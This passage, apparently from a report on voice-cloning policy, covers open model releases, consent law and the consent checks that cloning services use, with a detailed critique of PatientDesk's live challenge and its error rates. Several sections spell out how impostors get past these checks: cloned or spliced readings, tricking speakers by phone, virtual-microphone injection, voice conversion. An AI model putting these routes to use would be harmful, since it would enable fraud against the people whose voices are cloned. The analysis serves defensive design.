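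The whole VoxCPM2 model was released in April 2026 with no restrictions on access. Anyone can clone a voice from a short clip in any of 30 languages, and can add a transcript of the clip for a closer likeness. OpenBMB, which publishes the model, says in its *VoxCPM documentation* that users must not infringe other people's rights or use the model for "any illegal or unethical purposes". It strongly recommends labelling published audio as AI-generated. The licence allows commercial use, but OpenBMB advises against it without rigorous testing.

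These conditions are looser than Kyutai's, since OpenBMB doesn't explicitly require the speaker's consent. They also aren't part of the licence. VoxCPM2 uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. The ban on unethical use may therefore be more of a request than a binding term.

Microsoft's terms for VibeVoice-Realtime are the strictest of the three. They require "explicit, recorded consent" for any impersonation, including satire and advertising, though the model is the only one of the three that can't clone a new voice as released. Strict terms are easy to write and give honest companies a clear rule, but there is little sign that they stop anyone else. VibeVoice was also released with a stated purpose, and people were using it for other purposes in less than two weeks.

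### Whether a temporary barrier is worth having

Outsiders have reposted files that developers withdrew and worked around parts that developers withheld, so a partial release probably won't prevent cloning permanently. It can still reduce harm for a while, and once a workaround exists, the effort of using it may still deter some people.

A rough formula separates these two effects. Let A be the harm that a full release would add in its first year, t the share of the year that passes before a workaround appears, and q the share of later misuse that the extra trouble prevents. The harm avoided is then:

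A × [t + (1 − t) × q]

In the invented example from the discussion of withholding, a full release added $77,500 of harm in a year. If a workaround for a partial release takes three months to appear and is awkward enough to prevent half of the misuse after that, the partial release avoids all of the harm for three months and half of it for the other nine. That is 62.5% of the total, or about $48,400. If the workaround appeared after only a week, the partial release would still avoid about $39,500, so on these assumptions the workaround's inconvenience matters more than the delay.

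But the inconvenience may not last, because only one person has to do the difficult work. If they share a version that is as easy to install as the original, q falls close to zero. With a three-month delay, the harm avoided would then be about $19,400. These values of t and q are guesses, and a developer should probably assume a low q for a popular model.

The formula also depends on A, which is small when criminals already have something as good. When Kyutai released Kyutai TTS, it compared how closely that model and several others matched a speaker's voice. In English, Kyutai TTS scored 77.1, while CSM, which the company Sesame had already made public, scored 82.5. Withholding the embedding network therefore can't have done much to prevent good English clones. In French, Kyutai TTS scored 78.7, against 63.8 for the best ElevenLabs model and 61.1 for Dia, the only other competitor with a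 French score. Kyutai gave no French score for CSM, presumably because CSM didn't support the language. The restriction therefore probably protected French speakers, if it protected anyone.

The same goes for Voxtral TTS. Pocket TTS could already clone English speakers when Mistral released its model in March 2026, and VoxCPM2 followed in April with support for all nine of Voxtral's languages. Judging by these models alone, leaving out Voxtral's encoder delayed criminals' access to voice cloning in languages such as Hindi and Arabic by about a month. Because the encoder is missing, Voxtral TTS also isn't good evidence that releasing Meta's Voicebox today would add little risk. VoxCPM2 and Pocket TTS are better evidence, because people can clone voices with the published files.

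One advantage of partial release over keeping a model entirely private is that companies building detectors can download it and generate as much speech as they like. The speech will be in preset voices, but the same decoder produces the sound, so it probably carries many of the same traces as cloned speech would. If the developer later adds cloning, those companies' detectors would already be trained on the model's output.

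Holding back a voice-cloning model mainly harms people who need their own voice cloned, and a developer can reduce that harm by offering cloning through a hosted service. Mistral does this, whatever its motive. Businesses and hobbyists can run its preset voices themselves, though not commercially, while anyone who wants a new voice has to use an account that Mistral can close. The protection this gives depends on what the hosted service requires before it clones a voice. In its announcement, Mistral invites users to "record your own" voice but doesn't mention any check that the voice is theirs.

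## Obtaining and recording consent

To check consent, a hosted service has to know whose permission counts and what that permission should cover. Legislators have started to answer both questions, mainly for performers. Cloning services usually collect much less than legislators would require.

### Who may permit a clone

In most cases, the speaker gives consent. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) sets out in detail who else may consent. The bill, which isn't law, would give every person a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and it covers the same cases that a cloning service meets.

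Under the bill, a living person can license the right but can't sell it outright. An employer or studio therefore gets only the uses that its licence describes, even if it owns many recordings of the person. Companies often hold years of recordings of an employee's calls or an actor's sessions, but permission to record someone doesn't include permission to clone their voice. The two voice actors who sued the cloning company Lovo allege that it ignored this difference. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, they took recording jobs through the freelancing site Fiverr, believing the recordings were for research, and later discovered their voices in YouTube videos and podcasts.

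California has legislated against vague contracts of this kind. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *Your Voice, Your Likeness, Your Rights* explains that a clause letting a studio use a replica for work the performer would have done in person is now unenforceable, unless the performer had legal representation and the contract clearly describes the use. Unions can also negotiate terms, and the NO FAKES bill waives its licence requirements where a collective agreement already deals with digital replicas.

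Under the bill, an authorised representative, normally a parent or guardian, can sign a licence for a child, but a court must also approve it. The licence lasts at most five years and ends when the child turns 18. Spain's draft law would let people consent to the use of their own image from 16, according to CADE's *Spain moves to curb AI deepfakes with new consent rules*.

After a person dies, the decision to allow a voice clone usually passes to their estate. California requires the estate's consent for commercial replicas of dead performers, and Mondaq's *New York State of Mind* describes a similar rule in New York. The NO FAKES bill would give heirs rights to the voice for ten years, with five-year extensions for as long as they can show active public use of it, up to 70 years after the death. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) reports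 that existing state terms range from 10 to 100 years, so a company cloning a narrator who died 15 years ago may need permission in one state and not in another.

### Legal rights in a voice

American law on voices is mostly state law, based on the right of publicity, which lets people stop others from exploiting their identity commercially. Inside Global Tech's *Tennessee Enacts Legislation to Protect Musicians from AI-Generated Voice Impersonations* (2024) describes Tennessee's ELVIS Act of March 2024, which gives each person a property right in the use of their voice. Since January 2025, Illinois has banned people from knowingly distributing an unauthorised digital replica to the public, according to Route Fifty's *States move to protect recording artists from AI-generated likenesses* (2024). WashU Law's *Intellectual Property* also lists replica laws in Arkansas, California, Montana and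 New York.

Lovo's case tested whether an older New York statute covers voice clones. Lovo argued that a recent amendment protecting digital replicas of dead performers implied that the statute excluded living people. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), a federal judge rejected this argument in July 2025, finding that the statute already protected living people before the amendment and that a voice clone is a recognisable representation of someone's identity. The judge was ruling on Lovo's motion to dismiss, so the actors still had to prove their allegations.

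Of the actors' other claims, those for breach of contract and under consumer protection law survived, but Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, notes that the judge rejected the trademark theories and most of the copyright ones. Copyright is a poor fit because it protects a particular recording, and a clone produces new ones. The New York statute covers only commercial use, so it would be harder to apply to a fake recording made to get a school principal fired.

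The NO FAKES bill would apply nationwide. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block by objecting. Senator Ted Cruz objected, which left the bill without a vote of the full Senate. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) says that Cruz had voted for the bill in committee but now raised free speech concerns, including about satire.

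Trendacosta (2026) shared Cruz's concern about speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta had argued in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. The bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody. The 2026 version also lets people contest a removal, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office. But a platform escapes liability if it promptly removes whatever someone complains about, so it would have little reason to defend a borderline parody.

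Denmark has the best-known European proposal. It would forbid anyone to make a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent, according to the English text in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025). Satire and parody would be exempt, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously threaten someone's rights or interests. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the law would also give people a legal basis to have imitations removed under the EU's existing rules for online platforms.

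The Danish law has been delayed. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) gave 31 March 2026 as the expected start date, and the European Parliamentary Research Service expected July. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 1 June. *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) compares the Danish text with one by a Dutch member of parliament. Spain's cabinet approved its draft in January 2026. Aaj News' *Spain moves to curb AI deepfakes, tighten consent rules on images* reports that the draft would ban AI-generated voices in advertising without consent, but that it still had to go through consultations before reaching parliament.

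Verfassungsblog points out that European countries have traditionally treated a person's voice as part of their personality, which they can defend but not transfer. Denmark would model the new right on copyright instead. That would give victims a familiar kind of claim but could also make a voice easier to sign away. That risk is presumably why the NO FAKES bill forbids an outright sale during a person's lifetime.

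These laws offer limited help to a developer designing a consent check, because they mostly apply when someone publishes a clone. Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act* says that the Danish provision doesn't cover making one. The NO FAKES bill also deals with replicas made available to the public, so a scam call to one person using a cloned voice might fall outside it, though the call would still be fraud.

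The NO FAKES bill would cover some makers of cloning tools. A company would be liable if its product is mainly designed to replicate a "specifically identified individual" without authorisation, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. The company would also have to know this or deliberately avoid finding out. A website that advertises unauthorised copies of one singer's voice would probably meet this test. A general cloning service probably wouldn't, and its maker wouldn't be liable under the bill for replicas its users publish. Tennessee has a similar test, which the law firm Proskauer calls novel, for technology whose "primary purpose or function" is making unauthorised replicas. So even if the bill passes, a general service could go on accepting a ticked box as confirmation of consent.

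### What the speaker should agree to

New York's rules for fashion models give the most useful list of terms for a consent agreement. According to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, anyone using a replica of a model's face, body or voice needs clear written consent, separate from the agreement with the model's agency. The consent must state the scope, purpose, rate of pay and length of use. Keeping it separate makes it harder to hide permission for a clone in a contract the model must sign to get work.

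The purpose is the most important part of consent, because a voice recorded for a museum's audio guide could also be used to advertise loans. The NO FAKES bill would require "a reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. Narrating one company's safety videos would presumably be specific enough, but "all media" would not. If Lovo's recording jobs had come with such a description, the two actors would have known what they were agreeing to, unless Lovo had lied in the description.

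The bill also limits an adult's licence to ten years. A fixed term gives the speaker a chance to renegotiate as the technology improves. For example, an actor who agreed in 2016 to the use of their voice in a stilted telephone menu could hardly have foreseen a clone that reads novels.

Setting a fee is difficult because a clone can generate new recordings long after the speaker has left the studio. A day's studio fee may be fair for that day's recordings but not for ten years of new ones. The parties can tie the fee to the amount of audio generated, the period of use or sales, but they need to choose before the clone is made, while the speaker can still refuse.

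An agreement should specify which languages the clone may speak and who approves the translations, though neither New York's list nor the bill mentions languages. VoxCPM2 can speak 30 languages, and a speaker who knows only English can't check what their clone says in Hindi. A clone that speaks Hindi may also take work from the Hindi actor who would otherwise have dubbed a film.

Withdrawal terms need careful drafting because a hosted service can't retrieve audio that a customer has already published. It can only stop generating new speech and delete the reference recording, along with the adapter if it made a fine-tuned clone. The NO FAKES bill would let a licensee keep using finished recordings after the licence ends, as long as the use fits the original terms. An audiobook made in the last year of a licence could therefore stay on sale for decades. A speaker who wants to prevent this has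 to negotiate it into the contract, with a deadline for deletion and a list of everyone who holds a copy. Even those terms may fail if the model has open weights, as Kyutai warns people who donate their voices to it.

### Ticking a box and reading a sentence

Ticking the box for an attestation takes a second. The speaker takes no part in this and may never learn of it.

A consent recording requires the speaker's participation, or at least their voice. OpenAI requires two audio files from the customer. In the first, the speaker reads a sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent" and then permits OpenAI to make a synthetic voice model from it. OpenAI provides a set phrase in each of 16 languages, and the upload fails if the speaker changes the wording. Read strictly, this rule would require a Spanish woman to call herself *el propietario*, the masculine form of "owner".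 Turkish isn't on the list, so a Turkish speaker has to consent in another language.

If the upload succeeds, the customer receives an identification number for the consent. The customer submits this number with the second file, a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate. OpenAI then compares the voices in the two recordings, but its guide gives no error rates for this check. The customer can reuse the consent for further attempts with the same speaker, but not in another project.

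In Microsoft's consent statement, the speaker gives their first and last name and says they are "aware that recordings of my voice will be used by" a named company to create and use a synthetic version of it. The customer also enters the speaker's and company's names, which must match those in the recorded statement, and can't change them later. The statement must be in the same language as the recordings used to create the voice.

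The names in Microsoft's recording make it better evidence in a dispute. OpenAI's phrase names only OpenAI, so an actor reads the same words whether the client is a hospital or a casino. If another company later obtained the file, nothing in it would show that the actor had never dealt with that company. However, OpenAI's speaker says "I consent", while Microsoft's speaker says only that they are "aware" of the plan, which doesn't show that they agree to it.

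Neither statement comes close to the written agreements described above:

| | Form | Uses | Duration | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES bill, living adult | Signed document | Reasonably specific description | At most 10 years | Not required |
| New York, fashion models | Written, separate from the agency agreement | Scope and purpose | Stated | Stated |
| OpenAI's phrase | Spoken | Making a synthetic voice model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
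| Microsoft's statement | Spoken, with both parties' names | Creating and using a synthetic voice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A service could reasonably leave the terms to a contract between the speaker and its customer. But neither company's instructions include submitting that contract, so the service can't know whether it exists. Asking for a copy, or at least a description of the permitted uses, would add little work when the customer is a business that already has to apply for access.

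OpenAI doesn't require a consent recording for a voice made from a written description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch, because there is no reference recording and so no speaker to ask. It forbids customers from requesting imitations of named people, public figures or fictional characters, and it doesn't allow children's voices. A description of someone's accent, pitch and hoarseness fits many people, so it would be a poor way to impersonate a private person. A famous and unusual voice might be easier to approximate. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the voices are unique, and two customers could end up with similar ones.

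### The Consumer Reports test

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its staff tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio with each product, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

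ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only asked users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required users to record the speech in real time instead of uploading a file, but NBC Miami reports that testers easily bypassed this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement. NBC Miami calls that safeguard somewhat effective, while IT Brew reports that Consumer Reports thought it easy to bypass.

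The two descriptions of Descript are compatible. An impostor who has only old recordings of a person will rarely have one of that person reading Descript's statement, but can generate it with another company's cloning service. A fixed statement therefore gives no more protection than the weakest consent check among the cloning services the impostor can use, and four of the other five products in the test asked only for the user's word.

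Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that those four companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, and calls for a technical way of confirming the speaker's consent. The test was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that it relied partly on what the companies said about themselves and that some didn't respond. These limitations hardly weaken the finding about tick-boxes, since a single unauthorised clone shows that ticking a box doesn't prevent misuse, but the results for Descript and Resemble AI should not be read as failure rates.

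ElevenLabs replied that it already had other safeguards. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* lists customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA" and a no-go list covering hundreds of public figures. The no-go list wouldn't protect an ordinary Consumer Reports employee. The voice CAPTCHA might have, but the testers reported that they only had to tick a box to make their clone.

Speechify's later practice is the best documented of the six, though by a hostile source. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes tests of Speechify in the summer of 2026. By then the service displayed a script for the speaker to read, as Descript had. But the testers found that it didn't check the words, so a user could say anything. A user could also skip the script by uploading an existing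 file. The only remaining step was to tick a box. An account required only an email address, and cloning was included in a plan advertised at $19 a month.

The complaint is an advocate's case, but these are simple observations that Speechify could easily refute if they were wrong. Speechify introduced a challenge to the speaker about two months after the date on the complaint. This replaced a typed name and email address, not the tick-box that the complaint describes, so the change may not have reached the product that the students tested.

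The Consumer Federation argues that a script the service never checks is deceptive, because people who see it will assume it protects them. This legal argument doesn't depend on any right in a voice. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, made a related argument in 2025. According to Claburn, who covered the study for The Register, she thought some of the companies might be breaking the FTC Act and state consumer laws. Gedye acknowledged that open-source cloning software complicates matters, but thought it worth pressing American companies to do better. If regulators accept the deception argument, a company with an unchecked script could be worse off than if it had no safeguard.

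### What the evidence is worth afterwards

An attestation is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. A user who ticked the box falsely has broken the service's terms, so the service can close the account and argue that the user is to blame. That requires knowing who the user is. Claburn reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new customers only for a name and an email address, either of which a user can invent. Descript was therefore among the worst of the six at identifying customers, although it was among the best at checking the speaker. An attestation is more useful when the customer is a company that has signed a contract and pays by invoice, because the service then knows who the customer is.

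An attestation also provides no information about the speaker. Two users could each claim the same voice, and the service would have no grounds for believing one over the other. Even an honest user may be mistaken, such as an employer who thinks that owning the recordings is enough to permit cloning.

The software checks the words in a consent recording against the required phrase and the voice against the sample. Passing both checks suggests that the two files contain the same voice, but it doesn't prove that a person spoke the phrase. Microsoft lets users record the statement live with a microphone button, but it also accepts prerecorded files, so an impostor can upload one instead.

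The fixed wording makes the problem worse, because a recording that passes once will pass again. An unpredictable sentence would prevent this reuse, but the speaker would have to be available to record it.

A consent recording is better evidence than a ticked box. A speaker who discovers an unauthorised clone can ask to hear the recording and say whether the voice is theirs, and an investigator can test it for signs of synthesis. A service should keep the original file, along with the date, the account that submitted it and the terms that applied at the time. It must also protect the file, because an impostor could use a clean recording to clone the speaker's voice.

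### People who can't read the sentence

The young patient whose doctors restored her voice from a school video would have difficulty with these procedures. OpenAI's guide requires the exact phrase and offers no alternative, so slurred or halting speech could fail the check on the words. A patient who managed the whole sentence might still fail the check on the voice, because their illness may have made them sound unlike their old recordings. Loosening the match for everyone would let more impostors pass.

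People who know that they will lose their speech can record the consent statement in advance, at the same time as their voice samples. A fixed phrase helps because someone newly diagnosed with ALS can read OpenAI's sentence now and use the file years later, provided OpenAI hasn't changed the wording. Microsoft also accepts old files, but the speaker has to name the company that will use the voice, which they may not know yet. A live test with a random sentence is safer against impostors but would exclude patients who can no longer speak.

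Someone who has already lost their speech has to give consent in another way. The NO FAKES bill would accept a signature from the person or an authorised representative, without a spoken statement. Many people with ALS can still type or choose words with their eyes, and could agree to detailed terms that way. Consent is harder to obtain from people with aphasia, which can affect understanding as well as speech, so a clinician may have to judge whether the person understands what they are agreeing to. A relative shouldn't take over the decision just because the person can't talk.

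The service also needs another way to connect the patient with the old recording. A doctor or speech therapist could confirm who is speaking in the video, and a staff member could meet the patient on a video call. This process takes time and creates an opening for fraud, since an impostor could also claim that their mother can no longer speak. A service could limit the harm by tying the clone to the patient's own communication app, so that nobody can use it to generate files for other purposes.

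Estates face a more extreme form of the same difficulty. Several states let heirs authorise a clone of a dead person's voice, but no heir can produce a new recording of that person consenting. A service that wants to accept heirs' permission needs a lawyer to check a death certificate, a will and perhaps a contract from decades ago, because speaker verification can't confirm an heir's authority.

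## Verifying that the voice's owner is present

In a live challenge, someone must read a new sentence aloud in the voice that the customer wants to clone. Nobody could have recorded this sentence in advance, unlike a fixed consent phrase. PatientDesk requires a live challenge before it makes a fine-tuned clone, and Saygili and colleagues describe the procedure in enough detail to work out which attacks it stops.

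### How Alania-2's challenge works

The customer uploads recordings of the speaker. The service then picks a Turkish sentence at random from about three million combinations and shows it in the browser, where the speaker has 15 minutes to read it aloud. Duyu, PatientDesk's speech recogniser, has to recognise the sentence in the reading. The service also computes a speaker embedding from the reading, compares it with the uploaded recordings, and refuses the request if the similarity is below 0.45. While this check is pending, Alania-2 won't generate the sentence for any customer.

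| Part of the check | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | Reusing a reading that passed before | Generating the new sentence with a clone |
| 15-minute limit | Collecting the right words over days or weeks | Persuading the speaker to read the sentence now |
| Speech recognition | Playing an old recording of the speaker | Any audio with the right words |
| Voice match | An impostor reading in their own voice | A clone, or a naturally similar voice |
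| Refusal to generate pending sentences | Using an Alania-2 instant clone | Using another company's clone |

The check needs both speech recognition and a voice match. Anyone could read the sentence aloud, so the voice must be matched to the uploaded recordings. Speech recognition is needed because an impostor could play back one of those recordings, which would match itself almost perfectly. Consumer Reports used similar playback to get past Resemble AI's live-recording rule.

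Three million sentences are enough to protect against someone who hopes an old recording contains the right words, but they may protect less well against splicing. PatientDesk calls them "combinations", which suggests that the service assembles each sentence from interchangeable parts. For example, six slots with twelve choices each would give 2,985,984 sentences from only 72 parts, and an impostor with recordings of all 72 could splice together any sentence. Few would bother to splice, though, since a cloning model can generate the whole sentence at once.

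The time limit matters most when the impostor needs the speaker's help. Fifteen minutes is long enough to phone the speaker, pretend to be testing the line and ask them to read out a sentence. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logging in to government systems, describe the same weakness in one-time login codes, which a criminal can trick someone into revealing and immediately enter on the real site. A shorter limit would make the phone trick harder, but it would also reject slow readers, and it wouldn't stop clones, which take seconds to generate.

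More explicit wording would probably help more than a shorter limit. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a demonstration in which the model starts only after the speaker says a consent phrase and the software recognises it. If PatientDesk put its random words inside such a statement, a person reading it over the phone would at least hear what they were agreeing to.

If PatientDesk's service did not refuse to generate pending sentences, an impostor could use it to make an instant clone from a stolen recording and have the clone read the challenge. But the impostor could instead use VoxCPM2, which also speaks Turkish and runs on a home computer. Companies could share their pending sentences so that their services all block them, but nobody could make a downloaded model block them.

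### Thirteen speakers

PatientDesk's reported error rates, 0.5% for owners and 0.45% for impostors, come from 84 pairs of recordings by the same person and 2,460 pairs by different people. The impostor rate amounts to about 11 of the 2,460 pairs. A single error in 84 pairs would be about 1.2%, so the owner rate can't come from counting errors directly. Perhaps the company estimated it from a smooth curve fitted to the scores. Saygili and colleagues don't explain the figure.

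If none of the 84 genuine pairs failed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3.6%. That figure comes from a quick statistical rule for runs without a failure, which divides three by the number of trials. If the true rate were 3.6%, a run of 84 without a failure would still happen about one time in 20.

Even 3.6% is optimistic, because the 84 pairs come from only 13 people. Failures will mostly come from the few people with unusually variable voices, so the number of people matters more than the number of pairs. None of the 13 had a problem, but the check could still regularly refuse as many as a fifth of speakers.

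The impostor rate has the same weakness. Thirteen people form only 78 pairs (13 × 12 ÷ 2), with an average of about 32 comparisons each. If all 11 false acceptances came from one pair of people who sound alike, the 0.45% average would be far too low for those two, who could pass for each other about a third of the time, and too high for the other 77 pairs, who would never be confused.

The two rates measure only the voice match, but an owner can also fail because Duyu transcribes the sentence incorrectly. If it got 1% of words wrong and the service required a perfect transcript, almost 10% of readings of a ten-word sentence would fail. The service may well allow small mistakes, but Saygili and colleagues don't report how many, or how often Duyu rejects a correct reading.

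At 0.45, PatientDesk gives the two kinds of error about equal weight. That seems wrong for this purpose, because an owner who is rejected can usually try again, while someone whose voice an impostor has cloned may never find out. By contrast, where NIST permits biometric checks, such as face recognition, it requires a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommends a false rejection rate below 5%. PatientDesk's false acceptance rate is 45 times NIST's limit for false acceptances. Its test was also too small to demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000. By the rule of three, that would take 30,000 impostor comparisons without an error, and the company would need 246 people to get that many distinct pairs of speakers.

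### Ten thousand requests

Suppose PatientDesk receives 10,000 requests for fine-tuned clones, 100 of them from impostors. At the reported rates, the voice match would reject 0.5% of the 9,900 owners, or about 50 people, and accept 0.45% of the 100 impostors, or fewer than one. About a third of the people rejected would be owners. If the false rejection rate were really 3.6%, the check would reject about 350 owners.

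The result looks good because of an assumption about the impostors, which is that they read the sentence in their own voices. Engineers call them "zero-effort" impostors. NIST's limit of one in 10,000 covers only this kind, so even a system that met it could be easy to fool with a clone. And someone who wants to steal a voice is unlikely to turn up with nothing but their own. The same 100 requests look very different if the impostors prepare:

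| How the 100 impostors respond to the challenge | Number the voice match would accept |
|---|---|
| Read it in their own voices | Fewer than 1 |
| Generate it with a fine-tuned clone | 43 to 83, at the pass rates Hong and colleagues measured |
| Have a similar-sounding relative read it | Unknown |
| Force or trick the real speaker into reading it | 99 or 100 |

Hong and colleagues tested a different verifier on Mandarin speech, with clones made from 20 minutes of audio, so their figures are only a rough guide to Alania-2. The true figure could be higher, because PatientDesk's threshold accepts far more impostors than the one in 10,000 they allowed. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would reject the average Alania-2 clone made from five seconds of audio, but not the average one made from 20 seconds, and it would also reject more owners.

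A relative could pass as the voice's owner without any software, because family members such as siblings often sound alike. Relatives are also more likely than strangers to get hold of recordings and know when to use them. PatientDesk doesn't report whether any of its 13 speakers were related. A useful test would include siblings, and parents with their adult children, and report their results separately.

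Voice matching cannot detect coercion, because a coerced speaker is present and the voice is theirs. An abusive partner could be standing beside them while they read. A staff member who talked with the speaker might notice that something was wrong, but nobody is listening when software runs the check.

### What other services check

Speechify's new challenge resembles PatientDesk's. The customer requests a phrase, shows it to the speaker and sends back the recording. Speechify then checks that a transcript of the recording matches the phrase and that the voice matches the sample. Each phrase works only once and soon expires. Speechify normally gives customers 12 months' notice before it switches off an old feature, but it gave less for this change because it regarded unchecked cloning as a safety liability. Customers can still use voices they cloned under the old rules, including any cloned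 without authorisation before September 2026.

Custom Voices, a service from Elon Musk's company xAI, asks users to record about a minute of speech and read a passphrase, which software transcribes as they talk. The service then compares the voices in the two recordings. xAI says this makes it impossible to clone an existing recording or someone else's voice, according to The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech*. That claim is too strong, because a voice cloned with another company's tool could read the passphrase. Chatly, a site that reviewed the launch, notes that xAI hasn't published false acceptance figures, so outsiders can't tell how well even the ordinary voice match works.

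Under ElevenLabs' stricter rule, a customer can make a professional clone only of their own voice, even if another person has agreed to be cloned. That person has to open an account, pass the check and share the voice through a private link. This is inconvenient for a studio with 20 narrators, but it prevents honest mistakes about who can give consent, which a voice match can't detect. It also means the speaker knows that the clone exists.

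ElevenLabs also limits retries. Someone who uses up their attempts has to wait 24 hours or ask the support staff, who can reset the attempts if everything looks correct. Limits like this matter because repeated tries raise an impostor's chance of getting through. If each try had an independent 0.45% chance of success, 50 tries would give a 20% chance. Real tries aren't independent, since a voice that scores 0.20 today will probably score about 0.20 tomorrow, but an impostor can experiment with different clones. Saygili and colleagues mention no limit on attempts.

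Among these companies, PatientDesk is unusual in publishing any error rates. Its figures are easier to criticise than xAI's only because they exist.

### Detecting a synthetic reading

A service can also use software to check the reading for signs of synthesis. This is the obvious defense against impostors who use cloned voices, but PatientDesk doesn't report doing it.

For the biometric checks it permits, NIST recommends that fewer than 7% of attacks with faked samples succeed. To meet that limit with Hong and colleagues' clones, a detector would have to catch about 84% of those that passed the voice match if they came from the least successful of the three cloning systems, and about 92% if they came from the most successful. The best commercial detectors do better than that on clean English recordings, but it is not known whether they can in Turkish.

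Detection should be easier here than on a phone call, because the service can require good audio straight from the browser, without a telephone codec, and can ask for another sentence when a score is doubtful. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of real speech would still stop 495 of the 9,900 owners, ten times as many as the voice match does. The best commercial detector, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, would stop about ten.

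*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) offers a method for testing such a detector more thoroughly than with one fixed set of clips. It treats a cloning model as a function:

x′ = g(t, x_ref, θ)

Here x′ is the generated speech, t is the text, x_ref is the reference recording and θ stands for the other settings. The tester can choose one speaker and vary all three inputs, or vary the speakers as well, to estimate how well the detector would perform across the full range of speech the model can produce. PatientDesk could do this with its own challenge sentences and recordings from consenting speakers. However, the result would hold only for the cloning models in the test, and detectors perform worst on models that are new to them.

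Impostors can also use voice conversion software such as Seed-VC instead of text-to-speech, which lets them read the sentence aloud with natural pauses and stumbles. Every detector in Sharma and Wang's test did badly on Seed-VC.

The chance of detecting a clone also depends on how the audio reaches the service. Playing a clone through a loudspeaker adds room echo and distortion, which a detector might notice. An impostor can avoid this with an injection attack, in which a program acts as a virtual microphone and feeds the file directly to the browser. Against Speechify, the impostor wouldn't need the virtual microphone, because Speechify receives the reading as a file from the customer's own software and has to trust that the software recorded a person.

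NIST recommends checking the microphone and the device it belongs to, which makes injection easier to detect. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has added detection of injection attacks to its criteria. But checking the device reveals little when the impostor uses a browser on their computer, since they control everything on it. An app on a locked-down phone would be harder to deceive, but requiring one would exclude customers without a suitable phone.

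NIST's guidelines encourage or require detection of fakes for irises, fingerprints and faces, but they prohibit voice comparison altogether. That rule applies to government logins, where the alternatives include passwords and security keys. A cloning service can't follow it as easily, because a password can't show that a recorded voice belongs to the person typing it. The ban is still a good reason for a service not to rely on a voice match alone.

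### Identity documents

A passport has the holder's name and photograph but no sample of their voice, so asking for a passport doesn't establish whose voice is in the recording. A scammer could submit their own genuine passport with a recording of somebody else.

An identity document is useful only if it can be connected to the voice. The speaker could read the challenge on video, so that the service can compare their face with the photograph and check that their lips match the words. Or a member of staff could make a video call and ask unexpected questions. A call costs more than a three-second automatic check and isn't infallible, as the fake video call that deceived Arup's finance worker shows, but an impostor would have to fake a face and a voice together in real time.

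ElevenLabs already lets customers request manual verification of a professional clone by sending supporting documents, according to Tessl's *PVC Verification*, a copy of documentation for ElevenLabs' programming tools. This makes more sense for ElevenLabs than for PatientDesk because ElevenLabs requires the account holder and the speaker to be the same person, so a document that identifies the account holder also identifies the speaker.

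For well-known voices, the best evidence may come from outside the recording. A service asked to clone a famous actor's voice can call the actor's agent on a published number to confirm the request. This works even if the recording is itself a very good clone.

Checking identity documents also helps investigators after a clone is used in a fraud, because a service that has checked its customer's passport can give them a name instead of a disposable email address. That may deter some people who are confident of beating the voice match, but it does very little against someone with a stolen passport.

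### Owners who sound different

Nobody has published false rejection rates for cloning checks by accent, illness or age, but vendors' instructions suggest what can cause a check to reject the voice's owner. ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning* advises people to take the check with the same or similar equipment as in their samples, and in a similar tone and delivery. The company's help page adds that they should read each line only once.

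PatientDesk's own measurements show a similar effect. Alania-2's ordinary speech scores about 0.91 when compared with the plain version of the same voice, but telling the model to change its style can lower the score to 0.80 or even 0.64. Because the voice is synthetic, neither illness nor a change of microphone contributed to the drop. A person who uploads a cheerful advert and then reads the challenge into a laptop while tired produces two recordings that differ in more than style.

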